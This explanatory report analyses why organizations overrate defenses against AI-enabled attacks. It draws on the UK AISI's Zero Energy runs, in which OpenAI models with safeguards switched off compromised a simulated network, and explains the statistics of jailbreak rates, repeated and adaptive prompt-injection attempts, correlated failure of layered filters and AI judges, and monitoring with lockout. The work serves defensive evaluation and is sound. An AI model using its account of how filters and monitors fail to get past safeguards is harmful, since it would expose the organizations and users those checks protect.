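# Why Organizations Overrate Their Defenses Against AI-Enabled Threats

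## What it means to overrate a defense

An organization overrates a defense when it expects the defense to stop more attacks than it actually stops. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated, well-defended company network and expected it to withstand AI attackers for quite a while. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, broke into the network in all 12 runs.

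When people rate a defense that they also run or sell, the rating is a self-assessment. An independent assessment is a rating of the same defense by someone who gains nothing from a good result. This report covers defenses against AI-enabled threats, which are harms that attackers cause with the help of AI, such as automated break-ins, fraud with faked voices or video, and misuse of a commercial AI model. Whether organizations generally overrate these defenses is an empirical question, and the answer could be no. Some may rate their defenses accurately or too low. Underrating is also a problem, because an over-cautious organization buys protection it does not need or holds back a product that would have done no harm.

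### Protective capability

People often talk about a network as secure or insecure, as if security were a property like size. It is closer to a relation between the network and whoever attacks it. Protective capability is the chance that a defense stops a given attacker, with a given budget, over a given time. In symbols:

C(a, b, t) = the probability that attacker a, spending at most b, has not got through by time t.

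For a fixed attacker, C never rises as the budget or the time grows, because the attacker can still do anything they could do with less.

AISI's network, Zero Energy, gives an idea of how much turns on these terms. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 in model use. For GPT-6.2 Astra the medians were 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. The same network therefore earns very different marks:

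| Attacker | Time allowed | Runs in which the network held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full test | All |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | About half |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 hours | All |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | About half |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Full test | None |

The rows don't contradict each other. "The network is secure" is true if the speaker means secure against Sol, and false if they mean secure against GPT-6.2 Astra with a weekend to work. Until the speaker says which they mean, the sentence is neither true nor false, just as "it is far from here to the station" is neither until we know whether the traveler is walking.

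The description must also include the attacker's starting position and what counts as getting through. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in Zero Energy gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Zero Energy had no security staff watching it, so the runs measure whether the models could take over the network, but not whether they could have done so unnoticed.

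An attacker's budget matters more than one might expect. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the defense survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, it survives one attempt 99% of the time, a hundred attempts 37% of the time, and a thousand almost never. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances. An attacker who repeats the same mistake gains little from the hundredth try, while an adaptive attacker, who studies the defense and changes approach after each failure, may well succeed more often than the formula predicts.

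A test result also can't establish C with certainty, because a network that stops one attack in five would still fail all 12 runs of a test about 7% of the time.

### Calibration

Protective capability is a probability, and a single outcome cannot show whether an estimate of it was right. If a company gives a server a 5% chance of a breach this year and the breach happens, the company may have judged badly or had bad luck. Measuring calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, avoids this problem by pooling many judgments.

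Suppose a security team gives each of 50 systems a 5% chance of a breach within the year. If the team is well calibrated, it should expect two or three breaches (50 × 0.05 = 2.5). By December, attackers have breached 12 systems, or 24%, nearly five times the stated rate.

Twelve breaches in a year could be bad luck if they share a cause. If breaches were independent, a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more in about one year out of 200,000. But all 50 systems may run the same remote-access software, and one flaw in it can let attackers into a dozen of them in a week. A team could be right about 5% as a long-run average and still have such a year. Twelve breaches with separate causes would be much stronger evidence that the team misjudged the risk than twelve with a single cause.

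Underconfidence is harder to detect than overconfidence when probabilities are low. With a true rate of 5%, the team would see no breaches in about 8% of years, so a year without breaches is weak evidence about whether the real risk was 5% or 1%. This is a reason to be careful with any argument that concludes from known breaches that organizations err in only one direction.

A forecast can also be well calibrated without being useful. A team that had forecast 24% for every system would have matched that year's overall rate exactly without knowing which systems were weak.

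### Three forms of overconfidence

Calling the team with 12 breaches overconfident doesn't specify what it was overconfident about. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) identifies three ways researchers have used the word.

Overestimation is believing that one's own performance is better than it is. For example, a bank thinks its mail filter catches 95% of the AI-written messages that try to trick staff into giving up their passwords, but in a trial with new messages, it catches only 80%. AISI's hopes for Zero Energy were another example.

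Overplacement is overestimating how much better one is than others. For example, a hospital group might believe it would spot an intruder sooner than most hospitals would, when it is in the slowest quarter. Finding this error requires measuring other hospitals as well as the group itself.

The insurer AXIS (2026) surveyed 500 chief executives and chief information security officers in the US and UK about this kind of belief. Among US chief executives, 65.9% believed their company would respond to an AI-driven threat faster than its peers. The share was 57.1% among US security officers, 53.7% among British chief executives and 44.9% among British security officers. No more than half of any group can beat the group's median, so if the US chief executives were comparing themselves with one another, at least 16 in every 100 were wrong. But the survey covered only companies with at least 250 employees,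 as Cybersecurity Dive noted, and a large firm comparing itself with smaller rivals may be right to think it is faster. The British security officers, at under half, show no sign of overplacement as a group.

Overprecision is being surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants. For each of 40 systems, a risk team might give a range of hours within which it is 90% sure that staff would notice an intruder. About 36 of the ranges should contain the true time, but a drill shows that only 20 do. The team isn't necessarily too optimistic, because the true times may fall below its ranges as often as above them. A security officer who is certain that her network would fall within two days, when it would last ten, is both overprecise and too pessimistic.

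People can even overrate themselves in one form while underrating themselves in another. In the experiments that Moore and Healy reviewed, people overestimated their own performance on hard tasks but wrongly believed they were worse than others, and the reverse happened on easy tasks. People can also expect to outperform others without expecting to succeed. The World Economic Forum's *Preparedness paradox*, an article on the AXIS survey, reports that only 44% of British respondents thought their organization could defend itself against AI-driven threats. About 49% of British respondents expected to respond faster than their peers. Some of them may well have thought that their own defenses would probably fail, but that their competitors' would fail sooner.

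### Error, overstatement and outdated ratings

A gap between a defense's rating and its test result can arise in several ways, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which one occurred. For example, a company might tell its customers that its network will withstand automated intrusion, and a red team (people or programs authorized to attack a defense to test it) might then get in within a day.

The company may have sincerely believed its claim on poor evidence. Moore and Healy's terms apply to this case, because overconfidence is a fault in what someone believes. Or the company may have knowingly overstated its protection, for example because its own testers had broken in the month before but the sales department wanted to keep the claim on the website. In that case, its private estimate may have been perfectly calibrated. It is also possible that the rating was correct when the company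 made it, and attackers have improved since.

AI can quickly make a defense's rating out of date. The three models in the Zero Energy tests all came out between July and November 2026. A tester with access only to GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded that the network withstood every attempt. That result was accurate for that model but a poor guide to the attackers that followed within months. KBY Technologies reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

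Investigators can often tell these cases apart, but they need evidence from inside the organization. They can detect overstatement by comparing the public claim with internal test results and private forecasts. A tester can check whether a rating is out of date by running both the attack it assumed and a newer one. If the defense fails only against the newer attack, the threat has changed. If it fails against both, either the rating was wrong from the start or the defense has weakened, for example because staff stopped installing updates.

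The line between sincere error and deliberate overstatement can blur. A chief executive may sincerely repeat a claim that the security officer knows is false. A firm that declines to run a test because it suspects the answer falls somewhere between the two. An old rating also stops being an innocent mistake at some point after the organization had good reason to check it. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because feedback from tests can correct a sincere mistake but won't help when a company already has the results and chooses not to disclose them.

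### Attacked organizations and AI companies

Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and public agencies judge how well they would withstand attackers who use AI. Companies that build AI models have to judge whether their safeguards will stop customers who want help with a crime. Safeguards are measures meant to keep people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what users type.

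OpenAI has published a figure of this second sort. On the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts that get through, therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement, but the rate is not yet a measure of protective capability because it doesn't account for who the attacker is or how many tries they get. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, since OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. It could be higher for a skilled attacker whose methods are not in OpenAI's test set.

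The feedback also differs. A company that suffers a break-in usually bears much of the loss and, if it notices, learns that its defense failed. When an AI company's safeguard fails, the harm mostly falls on others, and the company may never hear of it.

The two judgments are still connected. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy runs, so the results apply to an attacker who has got past those safeguards or has an equally able model without any. An ordinary company's security against a criminal with a paid OpenAI account therefore depends partly on OpenAI's safeguards. That protection may not last, because the NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027.

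### AI-enabled attacks in late 2026

For much of 2026, officials warned of a wave of attacks that had not visibly arrived. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported an NCSC official's view that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, yet observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 3 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still placed the danger in the coming months.

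Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Developers made these tools for red teams, but attackers now pair them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Compared with a human attacker working without them, the tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

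The NCSC saw nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting, and it judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is only indirect evidence that organizations overrate their defenses. It implies that most victims lacked some protection they could have had. Some of them presumably believed they had it. Others knew about the gap and accepted it; Horne spoke of vulnerabilities that organizations had tolerated for too long. An organization that leaves a known gap open is taking a risk, but it is making a misjudgment only if it has the odds wrong. The NCSC also learns mainly of attacks that somebody noticed, so its count would miss quieter attacks, including any that get past good practice undetected.

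Zero Energy followed many of the same good practices and was still compromised, which is consistent with the November statement because the attackers were different. The statement concerned what criminals were then using, while the AISI runs used two of the strongest models in existence with their cyber safeguards off. Responding to those runs on December 1, the NCSC said it was possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of national security standards. It also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. A company that had followed all of the NCSC's advice in November would have been well protected against an off-the-shelf attack tool running on a cheap open model. Nobody had yet measured how well such a company, with its own security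 staff watching, would have done against GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards.

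## Why a defender's own test results come out too high

An organization can test its defense honestly and without mistakes and still overestimate its strength. Sometimes the measured figure is too high, for instance when a company tests ten products and reports the highest score. In other cases the figure is accurate but people conclude too much from it. They read the share of attempts a defense stops as the share of attackers it stops, or they take a test without failures as proof that the failure rate is zero.

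### Repeated attempts

Suppose an AI company puts a filter on its model to block requests for help with break-ins, and the filter stops 99% of them. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting through, an attacker who makes n attempts will get through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that is 63% for 100 attempts. The filter works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, and the 99% figure is correct for single attempts, but the company wants to know how many attackers the filter will stop.

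The formula also holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true because some harmful requests are easier to get past a filter than others. The table compares three filters that each stop 99% of first attempts but have different weak spots.

| Weak spots | Requests that get through after 1 attempt each | After 100 attempts each | After 1,000 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
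| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Nearly all |
| One request in 10 succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Repeating a blocked request doesn't help an attacker against a filter with a few fixed weak spots, because the filter will block that request every time. A tester who tries each request only once can't tell the three filters apart.

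*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single p with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, α and β, describe how the chance of success varies from request to request. Under this model, the share of requests that still fail after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). In one simulation, α is 0.4 and β is 4, so the average chance of success is about 9%. If every request had that chance, fewer than one in 10,000 would still fail after 100 attempts. With the variation included, about 26% would. Putting an average rate into the simple formula can therefore make a defense look much worse than it is. But a test with one attempt per request would still badly understate the danger, because an attacker who got 9% of requests through on the first try would get about 74% through by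 the hundredth.

Variety among one attacker's attempts has the opposite effect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose 99 attempts each have a 0.5% chance of succeeding and one has a 50.5% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is 70%, compared with 63% if every attempt had a 1% chance. An attacker who tries a hundred different approaches therefore does at least as well as the simple formula predicts.

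### No failures in n tests

By the rule of three, if a defense passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A defense that fails against a share p of attacks has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing every test, and that chance equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications.

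A defense that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through within 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that 100 attempts have less than a 5% chance of success, a tester would need about 5,840 clean tests, or about 58 per attempt. Few organizations that report a clean test have run close to that many.

AI companies' tests are particularly small relative to the number of attempts their models face. Jones and colleagues note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand, but would happen about a thousand times in a billion queries.

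Similar tests also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 520 prompts without a failure put a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. But people often write test prompts by rewording a smaller number of originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. A standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of reworded versions and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

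Adaptive testing reduces the number of trials further. If a tester sends a hundred prompts and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A network that withstood 12 such campaigns could still fall to 22% of future campaigns.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. A bank that has blocked 300 fraudulent emails in a row has learned nothing about how its staff would respond to a phone call in the chief executive's cloned voice, and testing more emails would not help. A defense can pass any number of tests and still fail nearly every time in use if real attackers rely almost entirely on attacks that defeat it and the tests include hardly any of them.

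Clean tests still have value, but they are weaker evidence about rarer failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harmful output at a stated rate, or at half that rate. When the stated rate is 1%, 520 prompts with no harmful output favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. When the stated rate is 0.1%, the same result favors the lower rate by only about 1.3 to 1.

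Jones and colleagues developed a way to use a small test to forecast the risk from a much larger number of queries. They estimate each query's chance of producing harmful output, even if that chance is well under 1%, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. The method works only if later queries resemble those in the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a new approach.

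### Choosing the best performer

Suppose a hospital group tests ten filters on 100 attacks each and buys the one with the highest score. Unknown to the group, all ten stop 90% of attacks. Their scores will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Using the normal curve, the highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner should score about 90 + 1.54 × 3 = 94.6%. The exact binomial calculation gives 94.3%. From that score, the group will expect about 57 of every 1,000 attacks to get through, when about 100 will.

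Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, which compares the winner with the filter that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best filter's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's score must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best filter's score exceeds its own. If the tests are unbiased, the best filter's score equals its true value on average. The winner's score therefore can't be too low on average, and it will be too high on average whenever luck affects the choice.

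The curse is worst when the options are equally good, because the winner's lead is then due to luck alone. With three equal filters and the same 3-point standard deviation, the winner's score would be about 2.6 points too high. If the true rates were 3 points apart, it would be about 1.6 points too high, and if they were 9 points apart, only about 0.2. These figures rely on Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which more than doubled the expected disappointment for moderately different options after a reader found an error in their simulation.

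Testing all ten filters on the same attacks also helps. An unusually easy set of attacks would raise every score without favoring one filter over another, and Smith and Winkler observe that this kind of positive correlation reduces the disappointment. But if the attacks are too easy, the scores may still all be too high.

The curse can affect even a buyer who compares nothing. If ten vendors each test their own filter and only the one with the best result advertises it, the buyer sees one honestly reported figure that is probably too high. The same happens within a company when engineers try ten settings of one filter and report the best result. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each score toward the result expected before the test. A simpler remedy is to retest the winner on new attacks, where the filter in the example should score about 90%.

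### Layers that fail together

Security teams usually use several defenses together. An AI company might train its model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type, and have a second model check the answers. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the layers fail independently, only 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of attacks get past all three.

The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

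If three layers of defense are independent, the later ones do just as well on attacks that got past the earlier ones as on any others. But an attack that gets past one layer may be difficult for all of them. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks and each later layer misses half of those that reach it, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% get through all three, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if the layers were independent. Each layer could still miss exactly 10% when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal the difference.

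The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layered protection with techniques that each fail 10% of the time. It gives a combined failure rate of one in ten billion, which is the rate for ten independent layers. If each layer after the first failed half the time when all the earlier ones had failed, the combined rate would be about one in 5,000.

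Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs fail independently when people write them separately. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 1,255 times, while independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles, which was false at the computer's limited precision. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of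 a problem are harder for everyone.

AI models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are individually accurate, or when they share a developer or underlying design. A company that buys the two best models to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that one AI judge missed about half the dangerous actions that another had missed, whereas a judge and a set of fixed rules failed almost independently. Layers that work in different ways therefore probably protect better than several copies of a good one, although Yang's test didn't include an attacker trying to get past both the judge and the rules.

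Testing the layers together avoids the assumption that they fail independently. In 300 attacks against all three layers, a tester should expect seven or eight failures if the true rate is 2.5%, and would most likely see none if it is 0.1%. This testing becomes impractical when the claimed rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish the failure rates required of life-critical software or justify assuming that separate versions fail independently.

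### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Most of the calculations so far treat attacks as draws from a fixed collection, but attackers choose which attacks to use. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts adaptive attackers with static ones, who prepare an attack in advance without trying it on the target.

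Suppose a test set contains k kinds of attack and a defense lets through a share sᵢ of kind i. A fixed test with equal numbers of each measures the average:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k.

An attacker who has had time to find the most effective kind of attack succeeds at that kind's success rate, which is never lower than the average across all kinds. If a filter always stops 19 kinds of attack and never stops the twentieth, a test that averages the 20 kinds equally gives an attack success rate of 5%, but an attacker who eventually finds the twentieth kind will succeed every time.

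The more an attacker learns from each failure, the shorter the search. An attacker who picks among the 20 kinds at random, without tracking failures, needs 20 attempts on average to find the one that works. Ruling out each kind that fails cuts the average to 10.5. If the filter's replies let the attacker rule out half of the remaining kinds each time, five attempts are enough. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that a fixed filter does not adapt in response to these attempts.

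The test set also tends to contain attacks the defense's developers already knew about. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that developers published each defense it examines with an evaluation against the attacks available at the time. Such a score can be accurate, but it only measures how well the defense handles past attacks. It also becomes less informative as developers fix the failures it reveals, because the defense may learn to recognize those particular attacks but still miss reworded versions.

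He and colleagues measured this gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads while working for someone else. Averaged across defenses and two models, the success rate of the best attack rose by 15.8 percentage points when attackers could adapt. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

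The attack success rate measured in an adaptive test is not an upper limit either. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) limited each search to ten rounds and warns that a larger budget could raise the success rates. Sometimes an adaptive test gives a lower rate than a fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026) found this mostly with weak defenses, where blunt commands worked better than the subtler attacks its search produced. A real attacker could try both, so the higher of the two rates is safer to report.

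AI makes these problems worse by lowering the price of each further attempt. An attacker with a budget B who pays c per attempt can make B/c attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c). With p at 1% and a budget of $10,000, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success at $1,000 per attempt and is almost certain to succeed at $10 per attempt. The defense would get the same test score in both cases.

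Cheaper attempts also make more targets worth attacking. If a success is worth b and the defense stops a share d of attempts, an attack pays on average when b(1 − d) is more than c. To make it unprofitable, as *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives, the defense needs

d > 1 − c/b.

If a successful attack is worth $20,000 and each attempt costs $2,000, stopping 90% of attempts is enough to deter an attacker. If each attempt costs $168, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy, the defense would have to stop more than 99.2%. A company that found 90% adequate a few years ago might still measure 90% today and not notice that attacking it has become profitable.

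*Agentic AI Security* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4, now an old model, exploited publicly known flaws for a few dollars each, and notes that attackers can run many attempts in parallel. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the growth in attacks as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, divided by the same product without AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each one made, a defender would face six times as many attempts. In the paper's models, attacks generally increase, except those by the most capable espionage groups.

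In February, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argued that attackers have often adopted imperfect tools once they were cheap enough, in response to doubts that attackers would want such unreliable tools. The NCSC's November announcement of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks supports that argument.

### When tests underrate a defense

Tests can also be too hard. Testers often tell the attacker exactly how a defense works, because a defense that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret is out. This is sensible, but it tests the defense against a better-informed attacker than most organizations will face. A test may also give the attacker unlimited time or a foothold inside the network. It may also leave out the people who would normally respond, as the Zero Energy runs did.

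*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) added an AI defender to simulated networks that had been passive, and attackers succeeded less often. But the benefit depended on the defender's ability. In one scenario, a weaker model detected the intruder within about 20 minutes, then locked itself out of the system in the fourth hour. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same result as with no defender.

Monitoring can break the arithmetic of repeated attempts, because an attacker who has lost access can't try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the attacker locked out with probability q. The chance of ever succeeding is then

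p / (p + q − pq).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker locked out, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. Without monitoring, the attacker would have a 63% chance after 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed eventually. A test that switches off monitoring to save time would therefore miss most of the protection. But this calculation assumes that a lockout is permanent. An attacker who can open ten accounts has about a 62% chance, so the value of monitoring depends heavily on how hard it is to return under another name. Monitoring can also get in the way of legitimate work. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, found that a monitor able to revoke access cut security violations by about two-thirds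 but also reduced the number of tasks completed.

Counting any single success as a failure of the defense can also be too strict, because some attackers need a method that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes counting a request as a successful attack only if every attempt gets through. For an attack that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%, while the chance of five successes is 3%. Requiring every attempt to succeed makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who wants to sell a reliable tool, but not when the attacker needs one set of instructions once.

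The rule of three can also make a risk look too high, if people treat the upper bound as the likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can backfire in later calculations and recommends using other knowledge about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overestimate grows when someone combines several bounds. If ten systems each pass 300 tests without a failure, the correct 95% bound on the sum of their failure rates is about 1%. Adding up their separate 1% bounds gives 10%, which is too high because ten systems that each failed 1% of the time would almost certainly have produced some failures in 3,000 tests.

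People don't always overrate what they build. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate how reliable their programs were, and 21 gave a figure. At least 15 of them guessed too low, since their estimates were below 99% and even the worst of the 27 programs gave correct results in 99.03% of the tests. Those tests used random inputs, and nobody searched for cases that would make the programs fail.

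## Experiments on people's confidence in their own judgment

Knight and Leveson's programmers mostly underrated their work, but experiments on confidence have more often found that people overrate their own judgment. In a typical experiment, participants answer questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and state the probability that each answer is right, from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty. With enough answers, the experimenter can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the proportion of answers that are right.

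*Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) reviewed these experiments and found that most participants were overconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the project that produced the review, gives a typical result in which people's confidence averaged 80% but only 65% of their answers were correct. The errors were largest at the highest levels of confidence, where people who were 100% certain might be right only 80% of the time. People were also overconfident when they estimated ranges. When they were 98% sure that a range contained some unknown number, they were wrong 20% to 50% of the time.

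Confidence rose with knowledge, but not by enough. Across 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of correct answers varied from 43% to 92%, while average confidence varied only from 65% to 86%. In two nearly impossible tasks, participants had to say whether European or Asian children had drawn a sketch, or whether a stock would be up or down in three weeks. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, about the same as chance, and showed no calibration.

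On easy tasks, people were often underconfident. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked 28 students, 23 trainees and 21 experienced clinical psychologists to use personality-test profiles to tell psychiatric patients from medical patients. All three groups were overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time and only 83% confident.

Raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions made no difference to people's overconfidence, and knowing about the problem helped only in part. Perceptronics describes a test in which eight academic experts on confidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions. Their average confidence was slightly below their accuracy, so they had corrected the overall bias, but their confidence tracked their knowledge no better than untrained people's did. A security chief who reads about overconfidence could likewise cut every estimate by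 ten points without learning which systems are weak.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. If the effect reflects how people think, organizations are likely to overrate their defenses most against the attacks that are hardest to stop. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argued in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of the effect instead comes from how researchers measure confidence.

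One problem is luck in the accuracy score. If four people are each 75% confident and would each get 75% right in the long run, two might score 80% on a short quiz and two 70%. The high scorers would then look underconfident by five points and the low scorers overconfident by five, even though all four had judged their accuracy correctly. The ends of the confidence scale have a similar effect. Someone who is guessing can't state less than 50%, so any error in their stated confidence must be upward, while someone who is certain can only err downward. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for both problems in a review of two-choice quiz studies, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared.

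They also found less overconfidence when researchers drew questions at random from a familiar category than when researchers chose the questions by hand, and the difference in difficulty did not fully explain this. The same issue arises with red teams, which choose difficult attacks on purpose. A bank might expect to stop 90% of ordinary attacks and then stop only 60% of a red team's. This shows that the bank overestimated its defenses only if its 90% estimate was meant to cover attacks like the red team's.

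### Rating oneself against others

Moore and Healy measured all three forms of overconfidence in one experiment. They gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate estimates. The table shows their beliefs after taking the quiz but before seeing the answers.

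| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

As in the earlier experiments, the students overestimated themselves on hard quizzes but ranked themselves too low, and did the reverse on easy ones. The hard quizzes were so hard that students had little room to underestimate themselves, which probably explains some of the 0.79.

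Moore and Healy's explanation is that people start from an expectation and adjust it after seeing how a task went. They have only a rough idea of how they did, so they don't adjust all the way. They know even less about how others did, so they adjust that estimate less. If everyone expected a score of m and actually scored x, then on average

own estimate = w·m + (1 − w)·x

estimate of others = v·m + (1 − v)·x,

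where w and v are the weights that people leave on their original expectation, and v is larger than w. Overestimation is then w(m − x), and overplacement is (v − w)(x − m). One is positive whenever the other is negative.

For example, security teams across an industry might expect to notice 60% of intrusions, but in a drill with a new, hard-to-detect kind of attack, every team notices only 20%. With w at 0.25 and v at 0.5, each team will estimate its own rate at 30% and everyone else's at 40%, so it overrates itself but believes it is behind its competitors. If the attacks had been so easy that every team noticed all of them, each would have estimated its own rate at 90% and everyone else's at 80%.

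This reasoning assumes that people's impression of how they did is right on average. That is plausible after a drill, when the red team can list every intrusion, but not after real attacks, because a team mostly learns about the intrusions it noticed. Suppose every team notices 20 of 100 real intrusions, and one team later hears about five of those it missed. Its record will look like 20 out of 25, or 80%. Using 80% for x in the formulas, the team will estimate its own rate at 75% and everyone else's at 70%. It will overestimate itself by 55 points and wrongly think it is better than its competitors. Moore and Healy's model, which assumes accurate impressions, predicts that teams facing a hard task will overestimate themselves but rank themselves too low. This team ranks itself too high only because its impression of its own record is too good, which a list of the missed intrusions would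 correct.

The students' 90% ranges contained the true score about 73% of the time. This overprecision didn't depend on whether a quiz was easy, medium or hard, and Moore and Healy's theory doesn't explain why the ranges were too narrow.

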